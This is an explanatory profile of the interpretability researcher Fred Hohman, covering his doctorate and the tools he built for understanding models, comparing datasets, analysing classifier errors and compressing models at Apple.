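# Fred Hohman: from a Georgia Tech doctorate on machine learning interpretability to research at Apple

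## Who is Fred Hohman, and how did he come to work on interpretability?

Fred Hohman is a research scientist at Apple whose work combines machine learning and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. He designs interactive software that helps people understand machine learning models, which learn their rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. He earned his doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in 2020 with a dissertation on interpretability, and he has worked on the subject since.

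Interpretability is the study of what a machine learning model has learned and how it reaches its outputs, in terms people can understand. Suppose a bank's model scores an applicant too low for a loan. From the score alone, the applicant can't tell what to change, and the bank can't tell whether the model relied on the applicant's debts or on something it should never have used, such as a postcode that correlates with race. Interpretability research tries to explain how the model arrived at the score. In his dissertation, *Interactive Scalable Interfaces for Machine Learning Interpretability* (2020), Hohman points to real cases of hidden problems in models: gender bias in facial analysis, racial bias in predictions of reoffending, and vision systems for self-driving cars that fail when someone alters an image in ways no person would notice.

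Researchers have no agreed formal definition of interpretability. They disagree about whether a person should understand a model's internals, its operations, how it maps data to outputs, or how it represents data. Hohman acknowledged this in a Georgia Tech article about Gamut, one of his systems. He preferred to break interpretability down into techniques that data scientists could use immediately, rather than try to define it. He does distinguish interpretability from explanation. An explanation relates a piece of data to the model's outcome and can be accurate or deceptive, so people often need several explanations before they can interpret the model.

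### Mathematics, physics and a year of materials science

Before he worked on interpretability, Hohman studied mathematics and physics at the University of Georgia from 2011 to 2015, earning a bachelor's degree in each. His undergraduate thesis, with the mathematician David Gay, was about 3D printing the trefoil, the simplest knotted loop. The space around a trefoil divides into surfaces that all share the knot as their edge, much as the pages of a book share a spine. According to his curriculum vitae, Hohman turned this structure into a magnetic puzzle of 34 colour-coded pieces. He spent the summer of 2014 at Fairfield University in Connecticut, where he compared computer solutions of fluid flow equations with laboratory experiments on an ocean phenomenon.

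He entered Georgia Tech's doctoral programme in computational science and engineering in August 2015. According to Georgia Tech's *Alumnus Building Legacy through Dissertation; Mentorship* (2022), he arrived apprehensive and without basic computer science skills like coding. That probably understates his skills a little, because he had already set up the MIT General Circulation Model, which simulates oceans and atmospheres, on a computing cluster for the Fairfield project, and he says the puzzle also involved programming. He seems to have lacked practice in building software for other people to use. In his dissertation's acknowledgements, he thanks a labmate, Robert Pienta, for "practically teaching me web programming", and his first internship host for patience while he moved from writing proofs to writing code.

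Hohman spent his first year on materials informatics under Surya Kalidindi. The work used machine learning to predict a material's properties from its internal structure, and Hohman contributed to PyMKS, a Python library for that purpose. He was therefore applying machine learning before he began studying how people might understand it.

In August 2016, Hohman moved to Duen Horng (Polo) Chau's group, the Polo Club of Data Science, which combines data mining with human-computer interaction. He credits Chau with "taking a chance on me after one year of graduate school". Alex Endert, from a different Georgia Tech school, Interactive Computing, had introduced Hohman to visualization research during that first year and became his co-advisor.

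### Four summers

Hohman did the first of his four summer internships between his time in Kalidindi's group and Chau's, and by his own account he found his subject there. In 2016 Nathan Hodas hosted him at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Richland, Washington, and introduced him to deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, and to the problem of interpretability. Hohman built interactive tools that generate synthetic images to explain image classifiers. These images can show what pattern a classifier associates with a label, which can't be learned from a list of its correct and incorrect answers. The work appeared in 2017 at CHI, the main conference in human-computer interaction. It also carried over directly into his doctoral studies. In November 2016, a few months after the internship, he gave his qualifying talk on visualizing what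 deep networks learn.

In the summer of 2017, Hohman went to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena, California, to make interactive visualizations for current scientific research. Scott Davidoff and Arun Viswanathan mentored him there, in a programme that the laboratory ran with Caltech and the ArtCenter College of Design. That August he gave talks at the laboratory and at Caltech about Constellation, a system for visualizing cybersecurity in real time. Hohman says that a prototype from the summer was presented to the laboratory's leadership and won funding for use in the Mars 2020 mission. He says that Davidoff and three colleagues, Hillary Mushkin, Maggie Hendrie and Santiago Lombeyda, taught him to treat design as a process, to prototype early and often, and to consider the user at every stage. He attributes the dozens of poster-sized sketches that ended up on the lab walls in Atlanta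 to their influence.

Hohman combined the two strands in 2018 at Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington, where Steven Drucker mentored him. He designed and deployed an interface that let data scientists ask questions about a model. The work led to *Gamut*, a paper by Hohman, Head and colleagues presented at CHI in 2019. He remembers Drucker and Rob DeLine for leaving him free to choose problems and for giving him confidence in his research when he needed it.

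For his last internship, in 2019, Hohman went to Apple in Seattle and worked with Kanit Wongsuphasawat and Kayur Patel in a group working on human-centred machine learning. He was Wongsuphasawat's first intern. *Understanding and Visualizing Data Iteration in Machine Learning* describes the visualizations that resulted, which are for people who repeatedly revise the data they train models on. Wongsuphasawat shared technical expertise. Hohman says that Patel kept reminding him to aim big, and that the two widened his view of how research can have an effect.

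Hohman's dissertation committee is firmer evidence than these acknowledgements that the summers shaped his thesis. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Fred Hohman* (2020) lists six members: Chau, Endert and Chao Zhang of Georgia Tech, along with Hodas, Davidoff and Drucker, who had each hosted Hohman as an intern. Hohman told Georgia Tech in 2022 that he brought ideas back from each summer and worked them into the dissertation during the following academic year. His experience at two national laboratories and two companies also led to the dissertation's central conviction, that applying machine learning is "a people problem," because people gather and label the data, build and deploy the models, and live with the results. He argued that researchers should treat interpretability the same way.

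### Who paid for the research

Georgia Tech gave Hohman a President's Fellowship, which it reserves for a small number of first-year doctoral students, for 2015 to 2019. He also won a larger award, a 2018 NASA Space Technology Research Fellowship. Applications closed in November 2017, a few months after his summer in Pasadena, and Georgia Tech's *CSE Ph.D. Students Claim Three Prestigious Fellowships* (2018) announced his award the following April. The other two winners it named, Shang-Tse Chen and Minsuk Kahng, were also Chau's students.

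*Understanding Deep Neural Networks Through Attribution and Interactive Experimentation*, the summary of Hohman's winning fellowship proposal, set out two ideas he meant to combine. The first was to find which neurons in a network respond in related ways, and to trace the network's successes and weaknesses to particular structures inside it. The second was to let people test their understanding by experimenting with the model. With the fellowship's support, he later built Summit, a system for seeing what an image classifier has learned.

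The topic was unusual for the programme. NASA lists him alongside fellows studying propellant slosh in small satellites, heat transfer during Mars entry and medicines for deep space. Hohman argued that his work was relevant because scientists who depend on AI systems need to know when and why those systems may not work well in order to trust them. He also connected it to AI safety and to defence against adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a model.

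Hohman puts the fellowship at $80,000 a year for three years, 2018 to 2021, but NASA offered at most $75,000 a year in the call for his year. It offered up to $80,000 to the next class (NASA, 2018), which may be where his figure comes from. He graduated before the third year was over, so he may not have received the full $240,000.

A much smaller grant, $15,000 from Microsoft's AI for Earth programme for 2017 to 2018, paid for work on training neural networks to estimate how many people live in an area from satellite images alone. This would help in countries that cannot afford a detailed census. Hohman lists the grant among his awards, with Caleb Robinson and Bistra Dilkina as co-investigators, but Georgia Tech reported it as a grant to Dilkina, then an assistant professor, with Robinson, Hohman and Chau as collaborators. In *A Deep Learning Approach for Population Estimation from Satellite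 Imagery*, Robinson, Hohman and Dilkina (2017) found that their model's estimates, added up by county, were comparable to the US Census Bureau's county projections. Although the project was not about interpretability, they counted it as an advantage over older methods that a person could interpret the predictions directly in terms of the images.

### The doctorate, the job and the prizes

Hohman earned a master's degree in May 2018, during his doctorate, and proposed his thesis in December 2019. In the spring of 2020 he presented the work at Apple, Microsoft Research, Autodesk Research and IBM Research. He defended it over Zoom on 5 October 2020, and the committee approved it the same day. He received his doctorate in December 2020. He started at Apple in January 2021 as a research scientist in the Design and Visualization group, working in Seattle again.

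The prizes came more than a year later. SIGCHI is the Special Interest Group on Computer-Human Interaction of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing. According to Georgia Tech's *Thesis on Human-Centered AI Earns Honors from International Computing Organization* (2025), SIGCHI is the world's largest association of human-computer interaction professionals and sponsors or co-sponsors 26 conferences, including CHI. It gave its first Outstanding Dissertation Award in 2018 (Consolvo, Elmqvist and colleagues, 2023, *Updated Guidelines for Nominators and Endorsers of ACM SIGCHI Awards*). In 2022, it gave the award to Hohman; Aakash Gautam, who had worked with survivors of sex trafficking in Nepal; and Anna Lisa Martin-Niedecken, who had studied fitness games (SIGCHI, 2022).

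Two or three winners a year was typical at the time, though by 2025 the number had reached five. Departments narrow the field before the judging. Under the rules for the 2023 round, SIGCHI accepted one nomination per department, made by the student's advisor. The rules also explain the delay, since the 2023 round covered dissertations finished between September 2021 and August 2022, and the same window a year earlier would include Hohman's.

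Georgia Tech's College of Computing gave Hohman's thesis its dissertation award at a ceremony on 21 April 2022, according to the university's *CSE Students, Faculty Finish the Year Strong with Awards Ceremonies* (2022).

### Students, in Atlanta and at Apple

During his doctorate, Hohman independently mentored eight students (seven undergraduates and one master's student) on topics from fairness in machine learning to teaching tools. Two of the undergraduates, Ángel Alexander Cabrera and Will Epperson, went on to doctoral programmes in human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University. Hohman was also a teaching assistant for two large visualization and analytics courses, one with 214 students, and served as vice president of his school's graduate student association from 2018 to 2020.

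Hohman has described his mentoring as a way of giving back what he received on his own internships. He lists twelve doctoral students whom he mentored as interns at Apple between 2020 and 2025, though he dates the first two to the summer of 2020, some months before his own starting date there. The twelve include Cabrera, in 2021, and Zijie Jay Wang, also a student of Chau's, in 2022. Wang worked with Hohman on tools for machine translation and won the SIGCHI dissertation award himself in 2025.

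The interns' topics give a fair idea of what he has focused on. In 2021 they worked on reusable components for data science, and in 2023 mostly on compressing models. Angie Boggust of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the compression interns, returned in summer 2025 to work on the interpretability of large language models.

Hohman was still at Apple in 2026. The company's page for that April's conference, *ACM Human-Computer Interaction Conference (CHI) 2026* (2026), lists him among the reviewers.

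## What did his dissertation argue and find?

Hohman sees applied machine learning as "a people problem", so he argues in his dissertation that interactive interfaces help people understand models if designers start with what those people need. The first of its three parts is about enabling interpretability by finding out what questions people have about a model and building interfaces to answer them. The second is about scaling interpretability to neural networks, whose predictions depend on millions of learned numbers. The third is about explaining to people with no technical training what machine learning can and can't do. Hohman and his co-authors first published most of the chapters as papers or web articles between 2018 and 2020.

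### Gamut: what data scientists ask of a model

Hohman built Gamut at Microsoft Research with Andrew Head, Rich Caruana, Robert DeLine and Steven Drucker. They call it a design probe, a working prototype that researchers give to people mainly to learn how those people think and what they need.

They began by interviewing four senior machine learning researchers and five practitioners about what a person should be able to ask a model. From the interviews and the existing literature, they drew up six kinds of question. With a model that predicts house prices, for example, a user might ask:

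- which features of a house produced its predicted price
- what distinguishes five houses in one neighbourhood
- how an extra bedroom would change the price
- which other houses are similar
- where the model's predictions are least certain
- which features matter most overall

The dissertation presents this list of things an interface should let people do as the first "operationalization" of interpretability, though the team didn't guarantee the list was complete.

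Gamut answers these questions for one type of model, the generalized additive model (GAM). GAMs are easiest to understand by comparison with linear regression, which multiplies each input variable, or feature, by a fixed number and adds up the results. In a linear model of house prices, every extra square metre adds the same amount. A GAM also adds up one contribution per feature, but it replaces the fixed numbers with curves that it learns from the data:

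y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here y is the prediction, β₀ is the average prediction for the dataset, x₁ to xₙ are the features, and each f is the curve for one feature. A curve can rise, level off or fall. Its height at any point is the amount the feature adds to or subtracts from the prediction. For example, on the dissertation's curve for the quality of a house's materials and finish, a rating of 9 adds $50,000 to the predicted price.

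The curves together explain the model's overall behaviour (a global explanation), while the contributions for a single house explain one prediction (a local explanation). Hohman chose GAMs partly because they provide both, which let him test how much people value each. GAMs also perform competitively with more complex models on tables of data, and anyone who can read a line chart can read their curves.

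The dissertation shows what a local explanation adds by comparing two houses whose predicted prices are nearly the same for quite different reasons. The model predicts $190,606 for the first and $188,620 for the second, a difference of only $1,986. The first house has a quality rating of 8, which adds $22,295 to its predicted price, while the second has a rating of 6, which subtracts $14,340. Quality alone therefore puts the first house $36,635 ahead, so the other features together must favour the second by $34,649.

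Gamut shows the curves next to a chart that builds up each house's price feature by feature, with a table of the raw data below. The views are linked, so when the user points at the quality bar for one house, Gamut marks where both houses sit on the quality curve. Moving the cursor along a curve shows what the model would predict if that feature had a different value.

### What twelve data scientists did with it

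The team invited 200 randomly selected data scientists at Microsoft to join a study, received 33 replies and chose 12 people. Half had one year of machine learning experience, and half had at least three. In 90-minute sessions, participants learned the tool on a model of diamond prices and then explored two more models. One predicted a quantity, such as house prices or wine quality, and the other predicted one of two outcomes, such as whether a passenger survived the Titanic. For each model, participants spent five minutes coming up with their own hypotheses, then worked through about ten prepared questions while thinking aloud. All of them answered the questions, although GAMs were new to them.

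Hohman found that people interpret models for four reasons: to form and check hypotheses, to understand their data, to explain results to other people, and to build better models. Many participants said they trained models to learn about a large dataset, such as which features mattered most, as well as to make predictions. Those who reported to managers or clients had to decide how much to leave out because, as one put it, "different audiences require different explanations."

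All 12 participants used both global and local explanations, often moving between the two. Novices tended to favor local explanations and more experienced people global ones, while the most expert combined them freely. One participant noticed from the chart of a single prediction that many small contributions could add up to a substantial share of the price, which cast doubt on the common practice of looking only at a model's top few features. With so few participants, the link between expertise and preference is only suggestive, but the finding that people want both kinds of explanation is stronger because it had no exceptions.

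The study also found that participants were eager to rationalize what an explanation showed without first asking whether it was correct. A clear chart of a bad model could therefore make the model more persuasive. Hohman returns to this problem at the end of the dissertation, where he warns that interpretability tools should give people confidence without misleading them.

Participants rated Gamut highly, and all 12 wanted to use it on their own data. They found interaction so natural that they couldn't think how they would have answered the questions without it. This is limited evidence for interactive explanations, because nobody in the study tried to answer the same questions from printed charts, the usual way to inspect a GAM at the time.

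Hohman acknowledges other limits. Gamut covers only one type of model, and some participants knew more than others about the subjects of the datasets. One participant, who had a doctorate in statistics, worried about correlated features and suggested adding interaction terms. In the formula above, each curve depends on a single feature, so the model can't represent an extra bedroom being worth more in a large house than in a small one. The datasets were also small by the standards of 2020, and Gamut's charts of individual predictions become harder to read with more features. According to the dissertation, Microsoft deployed Gamut internally and incorporated it into InterpretML, its open-source interpretability toolkit.

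Hohman built a follow-up system, TeleGam (2019), with Arjun Srinivasan and Drucker. It adds automatically generated sentences to the charts, such as a note that two predictions differ because of nine features. A slider makes the sentences briefer or more detailed, in response to what participants had said about different audiences. Hohman illustrated TeleGam with a hypothetical user and left studies with real users for later.

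### Summit: explaining a whole class of images

GAMs could not match neural networks on images and language, so Hohman needed another approach for those. He found his research problem while writing a 2018 survey, *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, with Minsuk Kahng, Robert Pienta and Chau. Visual analytics means analysing data or models through interactive graphics combined with computation. The survey classifies research by why people visualize neural networks, who does so, what they show, how, when and where. In his dissertation, Hohman calls it the first comprehensive survey of its field.

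Hohman concluded from the survey that the field lacked higher-level explanations. Most work on image classifiers explained one image or one neuron at a time. To learn how a network represents white wolves in general, someone would have to search the explanations for many wolf pictures by hand for common elements.

In *Summit* (2019), Hohman, Haekyu Park, Caleb Robinson and Chau tried to automate that work. They used InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and ImageNet, a dataset of 1.2 million labelled photographs. The network ranks the correct class among its top five for 89.5% of images.

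InceptionV1 processes an image in layers, and each layer contains many units called channels. A channel passes a small filter over its input and produces a map with high values wherever it finds the pattern it has learned. Channels in early layers tend to detect edges and textures, while those in later layers tend to detect parts and whole objects. The strength of a channel's response is its activation. Summit turns these activations into a picture of a class in three steps.

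**Activation aggregation** finds the channels that matter most for the class. For each image, Summit takes the highest value on each channel's map, because an average could understate a pattern that appears strongly in only one part of the picture. Within each layer, it converts these values into shares of their total and records the largest ones until they add up to 3%. It then counts how many images in the class each channel was recorded for. The team decided against recording a fixed number of channels per image because that would have included irrelevant channels when one dominated and left out relevant ones when many responded about equally.

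**Neuron-influence aggregation** finds out which channels feed into which. The map that channel j produces is a sum of contributions from the channels in the layer before:

Yⱼ = X₁ ∗ K₁ⱼ + X₂ ∗ K₂ⱼ + … + Xₙ ∗ Kₙⱼ

X₁ to Xₙ are the maps from the earlier layer, each K is the part of channel j's filter that applies to one of those maps, and ∗ stands for convolution, which passes the filter over the map. Each term is one earlier channel's contribution, and Summit measures that channel's influence by the highest value in the term. For every image and every channel, it records the five most influential channels from the previous layer, then counts how often each pair of channels occurs across the class.

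**Extraction** reduces the class's graph, which has a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand weighted connections, to something a person can read. Summit scores the channels with Personalized PageRank, a variant of an algorithm for ranking web pages. A channel scores highly if strong connections link it to other high-scoring channels, and the personalized version also favours the channels that activation aggregation picked out. After 100 rounds of scoring, Summit keeps the top channels in each layer that together account for 7.5% of the layer's total score.

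The remaining channels and their connections form what Hohman calls an attribution graph, which he describes in the dissertation as the first scalable graph representation for understanding neural networks. A workstation with eight graphics processors produced the graphs for all 1,000 classes in under 24 hours, and anyone can explore them in a web browser. Summit shows each channel as a synthetic image that activates it strongly. Hovering over the channel brings up ten pieces of real photographs that also activate it strongly, to help the user decide what it detects.

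### Hands, fish and the strength of the evidence

The best-known example involves the tench, a yellow-brown fish that InceptionV1 classifies accurately. When Hohman and his co-authors explored the graph for tench, they found no fish or water detectors in the early layers but many that responded to fingers, hands and people. Detectors for fish and scales first appeared in a middle layer, and even those responded to the body of the fish but not to its eyes, face or fins. The team then looked at the photographs and found that most showed a person holding up a tench, presumably just after catching it. As a check, they examined the graph for lionfish, which people rarely hold because of its venomous spines, and found no people detectors.

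Other classes gave less surprising results. The graphs for black bears and brown bears share many channels but differ in later layers, which have separate detectors for fur and faces of different colours. A person would tell the animals apart in roughly the same way. The horse cart class resembles machines in the early layers, animals in the middle layers and machines again at the end.

Hohman and colleagues present all of these as exploration scenarios, in which they used their own system and described what they saw. They ran no controlled study with other users, so the examples don't show whether someone new to Summit would notice the hands, or would find them faster than by looking through the tench photographs.

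They also don't show how much the network depends on the hands. The photographs and the lionfish comparison make it very plausible that the network learned to associate hands with tench, but the team didn't cover the hands in the pictures, or switch off the relevant channels, to see whether the predictions changed. Such a test matters because Summit selects channels largely by how strongly they respond, and a strong response can be irrelevant. The team found five channels that responded strongly whatever the image showed, including one that detected the picture's frame. These had appeared as important in many classes, so the team removed them and generated all the graphs again.

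Hohman acknowledges in the dissertation's closing chapter that researchers who build interpretability tools often offer usage scenarios instead of evaluations, partly because nobody has agreed on how to measure interpretability. He suggests giving Gamut, TeleGam and Summit to working teams and observing how the teams use them over long periods.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic have since used the term "attribution graph" differently. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), it means a diagram of how a language model responds to one particular prompt, while Summit's graphs summarize a whole class of images. The researchers also alter parts of the model's internal activity to check whether the effects match the diagram, a kind of test that the tench example lacks.

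### Articles that readers can operate

Gamut and Summit are for people who already know machine learning. Hohman used interactive articles to reach everyone else. These are web texts with graphics or simulations that the reader can operate. He and Matthew Conlen of the University of Washington founded the Parametric Press, an online magazine for such articles, and published its first issue in May 2019.

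In *Launching the Parametric Press*, Conlen and Hohman explain that few people can write, design and program well enough to produce such an article alone. They therefore asked for ideas instead of finished pieces and helped the authors with whatever skills they lacked. They received 34 proposals, accepted seven and published six articles, paying the authors between $500 and $1,000. One author was a particle physicist at CERN, and some had never written code.

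Hohman co-wrote the issue's article on bias in machine learning, *The Myth of the Impartial Machine*. In one graphic, readers drag a slider to change how many people they sample from a population, then compare the sample with the whole. In another, they make a model's training data more or less biased and see how the model's accuracy changes. An earlier article by Conlen and Hohman uses 800 artworks from the Metropolitan Museum of Art to teach dimensionality reduction, a way of arranging complex data on a flat map. It first lines the works up by brightness, which any reader can follow, and only later introduces the algorithms data scientists use.

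Hohman wrote in his dissertation that more than 250,000 people read the Parametric Press and his other interactive articles within a year. That may overstate the number of readers. In their paper on the launch, Conlen and Hohman reported about 150,000 views of the first issue, and one person can account for several views. Both figures are large for doctoral work, but neither measures what readers learned.

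Hohman and Conlen discussed learning in *Communicating with Interactive Articles*, which they wrote with Jeffrey Heer and Chau for the online journal *Distill* in 2020. It draws on more than fifty examples and connects their techniques to research in education, psychology, journalism and visualization. Good evidence supports some of the techniques. For instance, readers remember data better if they first guess the trend by drawing it on a chart. Quizzes also help people recall what they've read, especially quizzes that give feedback and are repeated over time. Hohman told Storybench, which covers digital journalism, that such techniques produce a "moderate boost in information retention".

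But evidence that a technique works doesn't show that a whole article using it will, and the *Distill* paper concedes that there is little empirical evidence on whether interactive articles work. Laboratory studies may not reflect how people read at home, and large publishers won't share their data. The *New York Times* did reveal that only a fraction of its readers interact with its interactive graphics, and many designers took this as a reason to avoid them. The paper suggests that was hasty, because other research found that many readers will use interactive elements when they're central to an article's message.

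The other obstacle is the effort required. The *Distill* article compares making an interactive article to building a website, and says it often takes much longer than writing an academic paper. Researchers get little career credit for this work, and changes in web technology can break the result within a few years. Conlen's (2022) dissertation, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, still described the format as difficult and costly to produce, despite better tools.

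## What has he built at Apple for people who make models?

Hohman's earlier tools, Gamut and Summit, helped people understand what a finished model had learned. At Apple he turned to the whole process of making a model: gathering data, finding where the model fails, and shrinking it to run on a phone. The shift began during his 2019 internship, when he asked Apple's developers how they improved their models and learned that they often changed the data.

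### Changing the data instead of the model

Hohman led *Understanding and Visualizing Data Iteration in Machine Learning*, a study with Kanit Wongsuphasawat, Mary Beth Kery and Kayur Patel that was presented at CHI in 2020. They interviewed 23 practitioners in 13 Apple teams. Academic researchers usually compare models on a fixed dataset, but product teams rarely start with data that fits their purpose, so they keep revising it. One developer said that once a team has a good model design, adding or cleaning data usually improves performance more than changing the code.

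Most of the revisions were additions. Teams collected more random samples, sought out rare cases, labelled existing data in more detail, or made synthetic examples, such as 3D scenes under different lighting. They also corrected faulty data but rarely removed any. Some datasets changed once a month, and one changed every minute.

This makes progress hard to measure. Overall accuracy can hold steady while the model gets worse for some group of users. And if developers change the data and the model together, they can't tell which change made the difference, so many teams freeze the data while they adjust the model. "Fix [the data], and pray to god it doesn't change," one manager said. The teams do have to unfreeze it eventually.

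Hohman and his co-authors built Chameleon, a prototype for comparing versions of a dataset. They kept the modelling code fixed and trained a new model on each version, so any difference in performance came from the data. For any two versions, Chameleon sorts the examples they share into four groups: right both times, wrong both times, newly right and newly wrong. If 50 predictions become right and 50 become wrong, accuracy stays the same, but the developer can see that 100 changed. Another chart counts how often each example flips between right and wrong across all versions. An example that flips often may lie close to the boundary between two classes, or the dataset may have too few others like it.

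Two developers each spent 90 minutes using Chameleon on data from Apple products. One, who had about 64,000 sensor readings from phones, knew the values were skewed but was surprised by how much. The other had 48,000 records of how people used their phones and saw accuracy fall as the dataset grew. He matched one of the larger drops to the date of a change in the code that processed the data on phones.

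That's a useful discovery, but two guided sessions can't show whether developers would find such problems faster with Chameleon than with their usual tools. The researchers had also trained the models themselves, so the accuracy figures didn't come from the real products. And Chameleon handled only tables, while many of the people interviewed worked with images or text.

### Maps of data, and the gaps in them

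One of Chameleon's charts was a map of the dataset, and Hohman returned to such maps for images and text. They depend on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to pieces of data, such as sentences or images, so that similar items get similar lists. These lists are often hundreds of numbers long. Dimensionality reduction, the subject of one of Hohman's interactive articles, can turn them into a map on which similar items tend to sit close together.

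*Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) presents a free, open-source tool for exploring these maps. Donghao Ren and Hohman contributed equally. The team wanted to remove what they call friction, the small obstacles that stop people from looking at their data. A user can drag a file into a web browser, and the software computes the embeddings, draws the map and labels the clusters. It also charts other information about each item and links those charts to the map. In the paper's example, an analyst with nearly 200,000 wine reviews selects the wines with high scores and low prices, and finds that many are French.

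On an Apple M1 Pro computer, Embedding Atlas drew 4 million points at 60 frames a second, fast enough to look smooth, and more than 10 million at 25 frames a second. Two of its authors also compared it with five other tools on eight features, and it came out ahead. However, they chose those features from their own design, which made that result likely. Ren and colleagues left a user study for later.

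A map can also suggest what a dataset lacks. Catherine Yeh, a Harvard doctoral student, worked on this as Hohman's intern in 2024. She led the resulting paper, *Exploring Empty Spaces* (Yeh, Ren and colleagues, 2024), with Hohman as last author, and it won an honourable mention at CHI in 2025. The team began by interviewing 12 Apple practitioners who extend datasets with new examples, one of whom asked, "How do you know what's missing?"

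Their tool, Amplio, plots sentences as points on a map, where blank areas are possible gaps. The user picks a sentence and generates variations of it in one of three ways. The simplest is to instruct a language model, for example to rewrite the sentence in slang. Amplio suggests some instructions.

Another way is to blend two sentences. If s is the embedding of the first and e the embedding of the second, Amplio computes

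v = s + α(e − s)

When α is 0.25, v lies a quarter of the way from the first sentence to the second. A program called Vec2Text turns v back into words, and a language model tidies the grammar.

The remaining method adds or removes concepts:

s′ = s + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Each c is a direction in the embedding space that corresponds to a concept, such as ethics, and each w is a weight between −1 and 1 that the user sets with a slider. The team found the concepts by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits an embedding into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In one example, they started with the title of a paper about using cards to explore the ethics of AI. When they reduced "ethics" and added a concept covering cardinals, both the clergymen and the sports teams, the new title began "Cardinal Cards".

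Yeh and colleagues tested Amplio with 18 Apple employees who do red teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix it. The employees were asked to diversify a set of 1,000 prompts. They produced 1,218 new prompts, an average of 68 per person in about 24 minutes, and deleted only about three each. They rated the tool 4.67 out of 5 for ease of use.

Fourteen of the 18 participants ranked the language model method as the most useful, and ten ranked the concept method last. The concept method sometimes added unrequested content. One participant's prompt about spying on a girlfriend came back with a reference to watching people's knees. Blending sometimes just put the two sentences side by side. Both methods were still useful. One participant blended an insult to a politician with praise for him to get statements in between, which help in testing borderline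 cases. The language model tended to repeat the same sentence structure, and six participants ran into its refusals to write harmful text.

Participants largely agreed that Amplio improved on their usual, mostly manual way of working, but the study didn't have them do the same task that way for comparison. The team also didn't test whether the new prompts exposed more failures in a model, which is the purpose of red teaming. Distances on the map are also distorted, because it reduces hundreds of numbers to two, so a blank area may not be a real gap. Participants noticed the distortion when they drew a line between two sentences and the blends didn't land on it.

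### Which mistakes does the model make?

Once developers have trained a model, they need to know where it goes wrong. For a classifier, the usual chart is a confusion matrix, a table that compares the correct answers with the model's. Suppose a model sorts 300 photographs of fruit, 100 of each kind:

| Actual fruit | Predicted apple | Predicted orange | Predicted lemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 90 | 8 | 2 |
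| Orange | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| Lemon | 1 | 19 | 80 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right contains the 250 correct answers, so the model's accuracy is 83%. The other cells contain the 50 errors, 34 of which are mix-ups between oranges and lemons. The orange row shows that the model recognized 80 of the 100 oranges, so its recall for oranges is 80%. The orange column shows that 80 of the 107 fruits it called oranges were oranges, so its precision for oranges is 75%.

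*Neo* (Görtler and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 20 Apple practitioners about confusion matrices. Nine worked with hierarchical labels, in which some classes belong to larger groups, and 11 worked with multi-output labels, where the model predicts several things about each item. Ordinary confusion matrices support neither kind of label. Jochen Görtler, whom Hohman had mentored as an intern in 2020, led the work, and Hohman was the second author. The paper won a best paper award at CHI in 2022.

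Oranges and lemons, for example, are both citrus fruits, but the table above doesn't show that they are more alike than oranges and apples. In Neo, the user can fold them into one citrus class, which adds up the four cells whose row and column are both citrus fruits. The model then gets 194 of the 200 citrus fruits right, and its accuracy rises to 95%. The developer learns that the model separates citrus fruits from apples well and mainly needs to improve at telling oranges from lemons. Folding is more useful for a model with 1,000 classes, whose full matrix would have a million cells.

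Multi-output labels cause a different problem. If the model also predicts whether each fruit is sweet, sour or tangy, there are nine possible correct answers and nine possible predictions, which makes 81 combinations. One more label with three values would bring the total to 729. Görtler and colleagues handle this by treating the matrix as a probability distribution. They divide each count by the total, so the chance that a photograph shows an apple and the model calls it an orange is 8/300, or 2.7%. They can then use standard operations from probability theory:

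- Marginalization adds up the cells for a label the user wants to ignore, such as taste.
- Conditioning keeps only the cases with a certain value, for instance to show taste errors among apples alone.

Each operation produces another probability distribution, so users can apply several in a row. Neo can also nest one label inside another, listing the three tastes under each fruit.

Even a simple matrix can hide errors, because correct answers usually far outnumber them and dominate the colours. Errors get harder to see as the model improves. Neo can leave the diagonal out of the colour scale or rescale each row separately. The team tried rescaling on a model that identifies buttons, text and other elements on app screens to make apps more accessible. Rescaling revealed that the model often mistook ticked checkboxes for icons. This error had been hidden because text and icons were so common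 in the data.

The authors ran this demonstration and two others themselves, without a user study, much as Hohman had done with Summit. The lack of a user study matters less for Neo, because its results come from simple arithmetic on counts that developers already trust. It is still unknown how much sooner developers find errors with Neo.

### Fitting a model onto a phone

A model that runs on a phone can respond without a network connection and without sending the user's data off the device. But it has to share the phone's memory and battery with everything else, and it can't make the phone too hot to hold. Hohman was first author of two papers on this problem, both presented at CHI in 2024.

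For *Model Compression in Practice* (2023), Hohman, Kery and colleagues interviewed 30 Apple experts between March and July 2022. The experts described setting limits on each model's size, speed, power use and heat. These limits depend on how people will use the model. A model that filters live video has only a few milliseconds for each prediction, while one that can run overnight on a charging phone has much looser limits.

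To meet the budget, engineers usually look for a smaller model design first, then compress it. They most often start compressing with quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. Going from 32 bits per number to 8 would cut a model with a billion parameters from 4 gigabytes to 1. Pruning removes the least important parts of a network. It can make a model 10 to 100 times smaller, but if the removed parts are scattered, the model may run almost as slowly as before.

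Quantizing a finished model takes little effort but can reduce accuracy too much. Engineers can recover some of the lost accuracy with further training, or they can build compression into the training from the start. The second approach generally gives the best results but needs early planning, and one expert said it "has to be done from day 0, not day 100." Eleven of the 30 experts had experience with it.

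Several experts told the same story about a model that drew boxes around objects in video. After compression, its scores hadn't changed, but the boxes jittered. Someone eventually realized the team had quantized the whole network, including the layer that produced the boxes' positions. The experts concluded that teams should try compressed models on real devices as well as check their scores. Hohman and colleagues also warn of a more serious risk, that compression may remove what a model has learned about groups that are rare in its data.

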